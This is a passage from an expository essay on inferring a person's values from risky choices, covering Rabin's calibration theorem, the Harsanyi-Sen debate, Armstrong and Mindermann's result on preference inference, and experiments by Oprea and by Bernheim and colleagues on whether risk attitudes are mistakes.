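|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 | $28 |
| 2 | $64 | $40 |
| 3 | $100 | $52 |

Suppose she gives the answers in the middle column. Let w be the weight she gives to the better prize in a fair coin toss. Her first answer means that

w × u($36) + (1 − w) × u($0) = w × u($16) + (1 − w) × u($4),

and therefore

w × (u($36) − u($16)) = (1 − w) × (u($4) − u($0)).

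Her second answer gives the same equation with u($64) − u($36) on the left. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the steps from $16 to $36 and from $36 to $64 must add equal utility, whatever w is. The steps grow from $20 to $28 to $36, so the observer can conclude that money has diminishing utility for her. If the weighting account is right, every step is $12 instead, and her utility is a straight line. Once he knows her utilities, he can return to the original ticket and work out w.

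The observer doesn't need to know how likely Clara thinks heads is, so the method also works with events such as rain, provided that money is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. However, each question depends on the previous answer, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Clara could also exaggerate her first answer to make later lotteries more attractive. Bleichrodt and colleagues used linked questions in an experiment and thought it practically impossible for participants to see how to exploit them.

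Choices from a budget can also separate curvature from weighting. Suppose Clara has 10 tokens, and tickets that pay $1 on heads cost 1 token while tickets that pay $1 on tails cost 2. On the square-root account, she buys four times as many heads tickets as tails tickets. On the weighting account, she buys equal numbers because the worse result counts three times as much as the better one, and she would do so until one kind of ticket cost more than three times as much as the other. *Confronting Theory with Experimental Data and vice versa* (2009) uses this difference to estimate the curvature of each person's utility and the extra weight they put on the worse state from their budget choices.

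### Rabin's calibration result

The square-root account applies the square root only to Clara's winnings. Economists usually apply utility to a person's total wealth, which makes a large difference. If Clara has $10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth, she should value the original ticket at $49.94. For someone with savings, an extra $100 barely lowers the value of a dollar.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed that no plausible curve avoids this problem. Suppose that Clara refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, and would refuse it however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, the 11 dollars she might gain are worth no more to her than the 10 she might lose, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. If a dollar also never becomes more valuable as she gets richer, then a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to her when she is $11 richer than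 now as when she is $10 poorer. Repeating the argument at higher levels of wealth shows that a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value every time she becomes $21 richer. When she is $210 richer, it is worth at most 39% as much as now, and when she is $1,050 richer, less than 1%.

Even an unlimited prize is then worth little. Measured in dollars at their present value to her, its worth is at most

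21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231.

Each dollar becomes at least a tenth more valuable to her with every $21 she loses, so losing $168 lowers her utility by at least 240 of the same units. She must therefore refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $168, however much she might win. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, obtains a stricter result for this bet and lists many others.

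| If she always refuses an even chance to | she must also refuse an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $11 | lose $100 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $10,000 or gain $12,500 | lose $60,000 or gain any sum |

Many people would refuse the small bets but almost nobody would refuse the large ones, so an observer who explains a small refusal by diminishing utility gets the agent's values badly wrong. Suppose Clara would sell her original ticket for $25 at every level of wealth. Under the standard utility function with this property, each extra $100 she has reduces the value of another dollar to her to about an eleventh of what it was. Rabin concludes that aversion to modest risks has nothing to do with the diminishing utility of wealth. He accepts that diminishing utility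 probably explains much of people's aversion to large risks, such as those they insure against. Choices about large sums are therefore better evidence of how the value of money declines.

#### Replies to Rabin

The result depends on the agent refusing the small bet at many levels of wealth. Gelman (2005) calls this the key assumption and a strong one. Rabin shows that refusing the bet over a limited range of wealth is enough to produce absurd results. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

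Some evidence also supports the assumption. Collins's *Anomalies in expected utility theory* describes a study in which 71% of a private bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, refused a small bet of this kind. That study compares different people, whereas the argument concerns one person at different levels of wealth. Bleichrodt and colleagues report a 2013 experiment by Cox and colleagues that addresses this. Most of its 41 German participants preferred a sure sum to an even chance of €110 more or €100 less, for each of six sums from €3,000 to €110,000.

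Other replies accept that people refuse small bets, but explain this without diminishing utility. If Clara values every dollar equally but gives the better result of a coin toss a weight of 0.25, she refuses to risk $10 for $11 at any level of wealth. Any weight below 10/21, about 0.476, would produce the same refusal. With a weight of 0.25, she accepts the toss whenever the gain is more than three times the loss, so she'd risk $100 for $310. Armendt presents Rabin's theorem as strong evidence that the curvature of utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

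Weighting also accounts for a case the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1963. His colleague refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but was willing to take 100 of these bets together. Expected utility theory rules out these choices if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every wealth level in a wide enough range. With Clara's weights, the single bet is worth 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100 = −$25. The hundred bets together are worth about $4,150, because they win $5,000 on average and have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

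Rabin favours loss aversion as the explanation, and Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether he was right. They offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of gaining €11 or losing €10, and 88% refused. They also measured how each student weighted the probabilities of gains. On average, students gave a prize half the full weight when its chance was 63%. When the researchers raised each student's chance of winning the €11 to cancel this weighting, 74% still refused. Prospect theory also requires correcting for how people weight the probabilities of losses. With that correction, the average chance of winning was close to a half, and 87% refused. The students' utility for money was linear over these sums.

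The researchers then offered each student the same final amounts in two forms. In one, students who had just been given some money could gain €11 or lose €10, and 78% refused. In the other, they chose between €10 for sure and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing, and 62% took the sure €10. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. The difference between the two forms shows that losses matter, but it is only 16 percentage points. Most students remained cautious when they could only gain, which the researchers attribute to pessimistic weighting of gains. So even in small bets without losses, caution is poor evidence that money has diminishing utility.

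Someone could also defend the square-root account by saying that Clara's utility depends on her winnings and not her wealth. The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued that expected utility theory allows this, because it doesn't specify what the outcomes are. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider such dependence on winnings a form of reference dependence, and so a departure from the theory. On either view, the observer has to know what Clara counts as an outcome before he can use her bets to measure her utility.

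### Whether utility measures how good an outcome is

Suppose that Clara values the ticket for $100 or $36 at $64, and every other test confirms that she maximises expected utility with a square-root function. The observer still can't conclude that going from nothing to $25 does her as much good as going from $25 to $100. Each dollar may do her equal good, but she may be cautious about risking that good and so maximise the average of its square root. Unlike Buchak's risk function, this kind of caution can't be detected from her choices among lotteries, because every lottery gets the same number whether the square root describes her good or her caution.

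The question became important in the 1950s, when the economist John Harsanyi used von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to defend utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. It starts with rankings of lotteries by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall. Harsanyi assumed that all these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumed that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and that if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking can be represented by the sum of the individuals' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, suitably scaled.

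Harsanyi's other argument imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Suppose Clara and Dan have the same preferences. One policy gives $100 to one of them and nothing to the other, while a second policy gives each of them $25. For an observer with an equal chance of being Clara or Dan, the first policy amounts to Clara's original ticket, a 50% chance of $100, and the second to a sure $25. Clara is indifferent between these, so the observer is too. The two policies also have the same total utility, since 10 + 0 = 5 + 5.

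Amartya Sen objected to calling this utilitarianism, and the economist John Weymark developed the objection. If every dollar does Clara and Dan equal good, the first policy produces twice as much good as the second, and a utilitarian should prefer it. Harsanyi's sum ranks the policies as equal because it adds the square roots of well-being. That is closer to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Sen accepted that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities help predict choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them in every discussion of welfare. Harsanyi replied that if these utilities determine which policy is best, refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

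Greaves describes Sen and Weymark's view as dominant, but its popularity may not be good evidence that it is right. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

John Broome applies the axioms to what is better for a person instead of what she prefers. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, he argues that these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. That alone doesn't show that the resulting utilities measure amounts of good. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992), he looks for support for that further claim in comparisons between people and between times. He had also written that Harsanyi perhaps overstated the theorem's support for utilitarianism,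 although Broome credits it with a remarkable link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality.

Comparing money received in different months suggests a test for Clara that involves no risk. Suppose she must spend any money in the month she receives it, and finds $25 in each of two months exactly as good as $100 in one month and nothing in the other. The square root fits this preference as well as it fits her bets. If each dollar did her equal good and she cared only about the total, she would choose the $100. The test isn't decisive, because she may dislike uneven months for their own sake, but agreement between the two kinds of choice gives more reason to think the square root measures something other than caution. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected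 utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

Greaves questions whether there was a definite quantity of well-being for Harsanyi to get wrong. She compares "well-being" to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She tentatively concludes that before the 1940s, it was similarly indefinite to say that one improvement in well-being was twice as great as another. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to adopt the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, and the dispute is about words.

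Greaves's argument would fail if there were another natural scale, and she considers several. If well-being is happiness, one could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, but there may be infinitely many. One could also measure whatever in the brain produces happiness, but nobody knows whether there is a suitable quantity to measure. Sen relied on introspection, which may be enough for someone confident that she can feel the difference between a small improvement and one three times as large. If Greaves is right, an observer who has fitted the square root to all of Clara's bets has nothing more to discover about how much good each sum does her, unless he first says how he would measure that good.

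### Whether a risk attitude is a value

Someone who acts on Clara's behalf has a strong reason to count her attitude to risk among her values. Suppose the weighting account is correct, and a trustee can buy her original ticket with $30 of her money. If he considers only her utilities and the odds, he'll buy it, since it pays $50 on average. But Clara would rather have kept the $30.

The argument against counting a risk attitude among an agent's values is that values concern what she wants, while a risk attitude concerns how she pursues it. On the weighting account, Clara wants each dollar as much as the last, and her risk function doesn't affect her choices between sure amounts. An official dividing a fixed sum between Clara and Dan therefore needs to know how much they value money, and would be mistaken to treat Clara's caution about tickets as evidence that she needs a second $50 less than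 the first.

Buchak's position falls between these views. She treats the risk function as separate from the utilities, but argues that nobody can reason about how to achieve their aims without one. Utilities and probabilities don't determine how much a possible benefit should count against a guaranteed one, so everyone has to decide this, including someone who weights benefits exactly by their probability.

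Defenders of expected utility theory reply that only expected utility maximisers are rational, partly because other agents can lose money for certain. Suppose Clara has one ticket that pays $100 on heads and another that pays $100 on tails. Together they guarantee $100. If she values each separately at $25, she'll sell both for $26 each and end up with $52. But her mistake is to consider the tickets separately, and someone who applied the square-root account to each ticket alone would make the same mistake. If Clara considers everything she owns, she'll refuse to sell the first ticket for $26. Buchak discusses the general charge that agents like Clara accept sure losses or forgo sure gains, and argues that neither this charge nor any other argument shows that only expected utility maximisers are rational.

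Sometimes a dislike of risk is a dislike of something that comes with it. If Clara sells her ticket because she hates the suspense, an observer should treat suspense as an outcome and give it a utility like any other. He can check by offering her a toss whose result she learns at once. If her price stays at $25, suspense isn't what lowered it. Buchak argues that risk-weighting can't be reduced to expected utility by describing outcomes in more detail.

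Loss aversion is harder to treat as a value when it depends on how someone describes the options. Clara, who is loss-averse, would accept $60 in place of the two-prize ticket if she had just received $68, but would want $68 if she had started with nothing. A trustee who wanted to respect her attitude to risk would have to decide which figure to use, even though the ticket could leave her with the same amounts either way. Bleichrodt and colleagues report wide, though not universal, agreement that such framing effects are irrational, and more irrational than weighting probabilities.

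## Separating values from mistakes

A trustee who manages Clara's money has reason to respect her caution, but not her arithmetic mistakes. If she sells her ticket for $25 because she dislikes risk, the price is evidence of what she wants. If she sells it because she misread the odds, he would serve her better by stopping the sale. He sees the same sale in both cases, so he needs some way to tell whether it reflects her values or a mistake.

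### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's values cannot be separated from its mistakes using behaviour alone. They model an agent as a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A planner and reward function fit the agent if, together, they produce what it does in every situation.

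Suppose a man often loses his queen when he plays chess with his daughter. Even if an observer knew every move he would make in every position, at least five explanations would fit his behavior.

| What he values | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| Making exactly the moves he makes | Always picks the best move by his values |
| Avoiding exactly those moves | Always picks the worst move by his values |
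| Nothing | Follows fixed habits |
| Winning | Plans a little way ahead and overlooks some threats |
| Losing | Plans as if he wanted to win, and overlooks the same threats |

All five explanations predict the same moves, so watching more games won't help the observer choose between them. If the observer warned the man that his queen was in danger and he moved it to safety, most people would conclude that he had overlooked the threat. But if he has only habits, moving a queen after a warning may be one of them. Any values fit his behaviour, because one can always imagine a planner that makes his moves regardless of those values.

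When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's moves, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces those moves. The accounts in the first three rows of the table need little more than that program. One of them, for example, adds a line that gives a move a value of 1 if the program makes it and 0 otherwise, and another line that picks the move with the highest value. These accounts are therefore about as simple as any account that fits can be.

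The plausible account, that he wants to win but overlooks threats, is probably longer because it has to specify which threats he misses and how often. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a buyer's values would have to say how much of each price is due to anchoring. If a preference for simplicity halves an account's initial probability for each extra binary digit in its program, an account 20 digits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

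Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the plausible account is longer. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the plausible account takes a single character. Their case against simplicity is strongest for the last two rows of the table. In any ordinary language, adding two minus signs, one to the man's values and one to his planner, turns the account on which he wants to win into the one on which he wants to lose. Simplicity therefore gives the observer almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

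An observer who could see how the agent reaches its decisions might do better. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She holds a full house, which only four of a kind could beat, and she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read the code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and the parts of a human brain don't have labels at all.

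### Assumptions about error

The argument comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers already knew that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the scale and zero point of the rewards, as with utilities. Some of it disappears when the observer watches the agent in other environments. For example, if a robot always goes down a corridor to its charger, it may be seeking the corridor or the charger, and the observer can find out which by moving the charger. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even after such tests, because the robot may be trying to avoid the charger and failing.

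The ambiguity matters if somebody wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function fits the agent's behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Most methods in the field avoid the problem by assuming that the agent, like the goalkeepers in Gerstenberg and colleagues' model, usually chooses well and makes random errors. This works badly when the errors are systematic. Suppose an observer assumes that a chess player who wants to win would lose his queen to a knight in one game out of ten. If the player has a blind spot for knights and loses his queen that way five games running, the observer calculates that this had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening to someone who wanted to win. The observer will probably conclude that the player wanted to lose his queen.

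Armstrong and Mindermann propose making better assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err, which they call normative assumptions. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. For example, when a man loses his queen in chess games against his daughter, an observer can't tell from those games alone whether he is a weak player or is letting her win. The observer can learn more by assuming that the man wants to win when he plays strangers for money. If he loses his queen to strangers just as often, he is probably a weak player. If he loses it only to his daughter, he may be letting her win.

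The proof therefore applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the agent, but most observers assume something. Still, calling a choice a mistake relies on an assumption that the agent's behaviour can't confirm. Even taking $22 when $24 is available is a mistake only if the person wants more money.

### Three tests for error

Economists have looked for tests that need only modest assumptions of this kind. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect reasoning, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a person who saves effort with a rough estimate may be acting sensibly, even if a calculator would have changed her choice.

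The most common test checks whether the person understood the problem. The observer asks her to describe her options and their possible outcomes, and excludes any choice where she gets these wrong. This finds only the misunderstandings the observer thought to ask about.

An observer can also ask how confident a person is that she chose well. In a 2023 paper, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied what they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether her decision is the best one for her. Such doubt might make people move their answers towards a middling value. Suppose someone is asked what a 90% chance of $25 is worth to her. She thinks it is about $22.50 but isn't sure, so she gives that figure a weight of 70% and gives the remaining 30% to $12.50, the middle of the range. Her answer is $19.50. For a 10% chance of $25, the same method produces $5.50 instead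 of $2.50. An observer might conclude that she dislikes risk when a prize is likely and enjoys it when a prize is unlikely, although she neither dislikes nor enjoys risk.

The newest test checks whether the same pattern of choices appears in a setting where it has to be a mistake. If people undervalue both a 90% chance of $25 and a guaranteed $22.50 described in a similar way, they may do so for the same reason. That reason can't be a dislike of risk, because the guaranteed payment has none.

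### Lotteries and riskless mirrors

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Participants saw 100 boxes of money, for example 90 that each held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay what was in it. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter would pay the average of all 100 boxes, so the participant in this example got $22.50 for certain. Both versions looked the same on the screen.

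The main experiment had 184 online participants, who each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors in an order that varied at random. Having the same people value both was central to the design. In most tasks, participants chose between the boxes and a series of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. The amount at which they switched to the sure money showed how much the boxes were worth to them.

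With the lotteries, participants behaved as prospect theory predicts. They paid more than the average payout for unlikely gains and less than the average payout for likely ones. They did the reverse with losses, and they refused 50-50 bets unless the possible gain was well above the possible loss. They behaved much the same way with the mirrors. The pattern for likely and unlikely prizes was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. Participants who showed these patterns more strongly in the lotteries also tended to do so in the mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% showed them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors.

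Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes, made because it takes effort to work out what a set of possible payments is worth. If he is right, an observer who infers from someone's bets that losses count twice as much to her as gains may have measured a shortcut instead of a value. Participants who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers or doubted their own choices showed stronger patterns in both versions. Oprea suggests that many people never set the problem up properly and make a rough guess. Arithmetic didn't seem to be the difficulty, since the results hardly changed when he used four boxes instead of 100.

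Valuations of the mirrors and the lotteries matched less closely in a group of 113 students who could win five times as much. For them, the pattern for likely and unlikely prizes was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea claims that such valuations are an unreliable way to measure attitudes to risk or loss, not that people have no real attitudes to them.

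#### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that the match came from confused participants, a case Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Before the tasks, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid, but valued the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

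Some participants may have thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which can produce the same pattern. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for boxes worth $2.50 and far too little for boxes worth $22.50. People who were careless in one version would also tend to be careless in the other, which might explain the correlation. One sign of carelessness is that 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of a prize above a 90% chance of the same prize, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

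In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea points out that his critics had also switched from means to medians. Even among participants who answered every question correctly, the mean valuations of the mirrors differ from the true values in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of these participants' errors go in that direction, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains. He adds that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules. People made fewer errors as they went, so an early wrong answer doesn't show that someone was still confused when the tasks began.

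Both sides can be right about the averages. Suppose five people value a mirror that pays $2.50, and their answers are $2.50, $2.50, $2.50, $6 and $11. The median is $2.50 because most of them got it right, but the mean is $4.90 because the other two answered too high. Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] "Complexity" 2* defends the median, arguing that the question is how most people behave, and notes that far more valuations were close to the median than to the mean. He would rather count how many people show each pattern than use either average.

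The mean is also weak evidence for Oprea's explanation, because careless answers would have a similar effect. When the true value is $2.50 on a scale that goes up to $25, people can err much further upwards than downwards. But neither average helps much in inferring one person's values. If Clara values every mirror correctly and still pays only $19 for a 90% chance of $25, other participants' errors are little reason to call her caution a mistake.

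### Applying the tests to the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared all three tests in experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. A typical choice was between $23 for sure and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The gamble was worth $1 more on average than the safe option in half the choices and $1 less in the other half, so someone who didn't mind risk would take the safe option half the time.

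Other tasks multiplied both chances by 0.2, so people chose between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. As in Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions, people tend to choose the riskier option more often when neither option is certain, which contradicts expected utility theory. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and Bernheim and colleagues measured it by how much the share of safer choices fell.

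In the riskless version of each task, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to calculate. For example, they might choose between a bag that paid $23 and one that paid 0.8 × $30. The second pays $1 more, so anyone who wants more money should take it.

To test understanding, the researchers asked some participants to list the chance and the payment for each ticket colour before they chose. They asked others to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and counted ratings below 50 as low. The table compares the risky choices that each test would exclude with those it would keep.

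| Test | Share set aside | Safe choices: set aside | Safe choices: kept | Common ratio effect: set aside | Common ratio effect: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 11% | 67% | 75% | 8 points | 15 points |
| Confidence | 11% | 43% | 78% | −15 points | 19 points |

Both patterns become slightly stronger when the choices of people who misdescribed their options are excluded, so the understanding test gives no reason to think that either is a mistake. By the confidence test, people who gamble seem to be making mistakes. An observer who trusted the matching test would instead conclude that caution is the mistake, because participants took the safe option 76% of the time in the risky tasks and its counterpart 64% of the time in the riskless ones, and the common ratio effect was 17 points in the risky tasks and 14 points in the riskless ones.

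Passing the understanding test does not prove that a choice reflects a person's values, because the test misses many errors. In the riskless tasks, where Bernheim and colleagues could tell which choices were wrong, people who had described both options correctly still took the smaller sum 3% of the time. Those choices made up about a quarter of all the errors. The researchers expect the test to miss more errors in risky tasks, which leave more room for confusion.

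### What people mean by low confidence

Suppose Clara takes an 80% chance of $30 instead of a sure $23 and says she is only 40% confident in her choice. She may suspect she miscalculated, or she may have no doubts about her reasoning and mean only that she could end up with nothing.

Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate how important each of eight reasons was in explaining why they were less than fully confident. Each reason came with an example about a man deciding which of two social events to attend. Four of the reasons, such as not having understood the options or having used an unreliable shortcut, imply that the person thinks she could have chosen better. The other four, such as finding the options almost equally good, don't imply this.

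For risky choices, a reason that implied a possible error ranked first or tied for first only 22% of the time, compared with 87% for a reason that didn't. The most common reason, which ranked first or tied for first for half of the choices, was that the chosen option might turn out badly. This explains why people who chose cautiously in the main experiment tended to be more confident, since someone who takes a sure $23 has no bad result to worry about.

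For riskless choices, reasons that implied a possible error ranked first 52% of the time. Answers to the same confidence question therefore mean different things in different settings, so an observer who has checked that the question detects errors in one setting can't rely on it in another.

The researchers repeated the study with 349 people, using a question that might work better. It comes from a paper by Enke and colleagues and asks how certain someone is that her choice is her best decision, given her preferences and the available information. A possible error was now a top reason for 38% of risky choices, a larger share than before, but the other kind of reason was still a top reason for 81%. These are people's own explanations of their feelings, and some participants may have misunderstood the reasons they were offered. But if people can't be trusted to explain their low confidence,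 an observer has even less reason to treat it as an admission of error.

Enke and Graeber found a link between cognitive uncertainty and people's choices. But a person's report of doubt does not prove that she would have chosen differently if she had reasoned better.

### Removing the confusion

The matching test depends on why people make errors in the riskless tasks. If they treat a riskless bag as a lottery, they will value it using their ordinary attitude to risk. Their choices in the riskless and risky tasks will then match, but the mistake is in the riskless task, and their choices between real lotteries may be exactly what they want.

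Participants described the options before choosing, and in 12% of the riskless tasks they mistakenly described at least one option as risky. In those tasks they took the "safe" option 71% of the time, with a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other riskless tasks the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to what correct choices would produce.

Bernheim and colleagues also tried to prevent the confusion. In some experiments, they reminded participants on screen that the task involved no risk. In an experiment with 1,200 people, they used a format close to Oprea's, in which participants received either the value of one ticket or the average of all of them.

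| Condition | Safe choices, risky tasks | Safe choices, riskless tasks | Common ratio effect, risky tasks | Common ratio effect, riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described options only after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Described options before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Reminder of no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Format like Oprea's | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
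| Format like Oprea's, with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

The patterns remain in the risky tasks but mostly disappear from the riskless ones. In the last condition, people still took the smaller sum in 27% of riskless tasks, but their errors no longer looked much like caution.

Oprea had suggested that people who got the training questions wrong were inattentive and used the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, they should have shown stronger patterns in the risky tasks too, but in these experiments their patterns were slightly weaker. He had also argued that feedback on the training questions corrected people's misunderstandings. But in the main experiment, people who got the practice descriptions wrong were more likely to misdescribe the riskless tasks later, even though they had received feedback.

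Some of the remaining match may come from people's doubts about their own arithmetic. In a further experiment, 375 people chose between riskless options whose payments appeared either as a number or as a formula. They chose the higher-paying option 93% of the time when only the other option required a calculation, but 84% of the time when only the higher-paying one did. People seem to have avoided sums that they weren't sure they had worked out correctly. This caution about their own calculations doesn't show that their caution about real lotteries is a mistake.

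Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the matching test doesn't reliably detect improvable choices. They considered six explanations for the match, three of which would make the choices between lotteries improvable, and found no support for those three. One reason is that people seemed to approach the two kinds of task differently. In the experiment that gave everyone the reminder, 82% said they made calculations in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said so for the risky ones. In Oprea's experiment, by contrast, 75% of participants said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for lotteries and mirrors.

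These experiments don't rule out Oprea's view. A reminder makes a mirror easy to value, because its value is just the average, but it doesn't make a lottery easy to value. Someone choosing between lotteries still has to work out how much the risk bothers her, and she may take a shortcut to avoid the effort. A pattern of choices could therefore disappear for mirrors and still be a mistake for lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues also didn't test whether loss aversion is a mistake, because they studied choices between gains. But they did show that matching choices for lotteries and mirrors are poor evidence of error unless the observer has ruled out confusion between the two.

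### Which choices an observer can set aside

An observer has good reason to disregard a choice if the agent misunderstood a fact she cared about. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, his choice is not evidence that he likes wasabi. It is not evidence that he dislikes wasabi either, since people sometimes pick the right option for the wrong reason.

An observer can sometimes correct for a mistaken belief instead of discarding the choice. Suppose Clara sells a ticket for $25 that has one chance in two of paying $100, and the observer infers that she dislikes risk. He then asks her to describe the ticket, and she says it has one chance in four of paying. By her description, the ticket pays $25 on average, so the sale is consistent with her having no dislike of risk. Laidlaw and Russell made the same correction for the doctor who ignored the ECG. It works only if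 the observer knows what the person believed and the person reasoned well from that belief.

An observer can also disregard an agent's choice of $23 over a guaranteed $24 if he assumes that she wants more money, since no attitude to risk could justify it. He should first find out whether she thought the $24 was a gamble. Disregarding this choice doesn't entitle him to disregard her choices between lotteries, even if they show the same pattern.

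The evidence doesn't justify dismissing a choice because the agent said she wasn't confident, or because it breaks the axioms of expected utility theory. It also doesn't justify treating caution about small bets or the common ratio effect as mistakes in general. Both persisted through every attempt to remove confusion, though they might still be errors. Bernheim and colleagues regard wrongly dismissing a sound choice as worse than keeping a faulty one. An observer who wrongly dismisses a choice replaces the agent's values with his own, whereas one who keeps a faulty choice may still detect the fault with another test.

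The hardest claim to support is that someone understood her options, reasoned correctly and still wanted the wrong thing. Bernheim and colleagues consider people who are said to drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. An observer can show that one of them has never thought about diabetes, or that she underestimates how likely it is or how much it would affect her life. In each case he has found a misunderstanding, and can expect her to drink less once she knows the facts. If she already knows them and still thinks the drinks are worth it, he can't point to a factual error in her choice.

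## When stated endorsements are evidence of values

A woman who knows the risks of sugary drinks and keeps buying them can tell an observer things that her purchases don't. Economists use the term "stated preferences" when they rely on what people say instead of what they do. How much a statement reveals depends on whether it is about a choice, the speaker's character or a principle. The woman might say that she would pay up to $3 for a can on a hot day, which the observer can check by offering her one for $2.90. She might describe herself as careless about her health, which no single purchase can confirm or refute. She might also sincerely accept a principle, such as that nobody should give up years of life for small pleasures, while breaking it every day.

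### What people say they would choose

Suppose Clara has a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the least she would sell it for is $25, her certainty equivalent. An observer who doesn't know this asks for her lowest price. Her answer reveals her certainty equivalent only if she understands both the ticket and the question. She must also believe that her answer may affect what happens to her, since otherwise she loses nothing by saying the first number that comes to mind. Finally, she must not be better off giving a false answer.

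In an ordinary sale, if the observer will pay any reasonable price, Clara should ask for more than $25, even though $25 is her true answer. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes this motive to exaggerate. Clara names a price, and the observer then draws a price at random, say a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. If the draw is at least as high as her price, she sells the ticket for the amount drawn. Otherwise she keeps it.

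| Price drawn | She names $25 | She names $40 | She names $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Keeps the ticket | Keeps the ticket | Sells for $15, and is $10 worse off |
| $32 | Sells for $32 | Keeps the ticket, and is $7 worse off | Sells for $32 |
| $60 | Sells for $60 | Sells for $60 | Sells for $60 |

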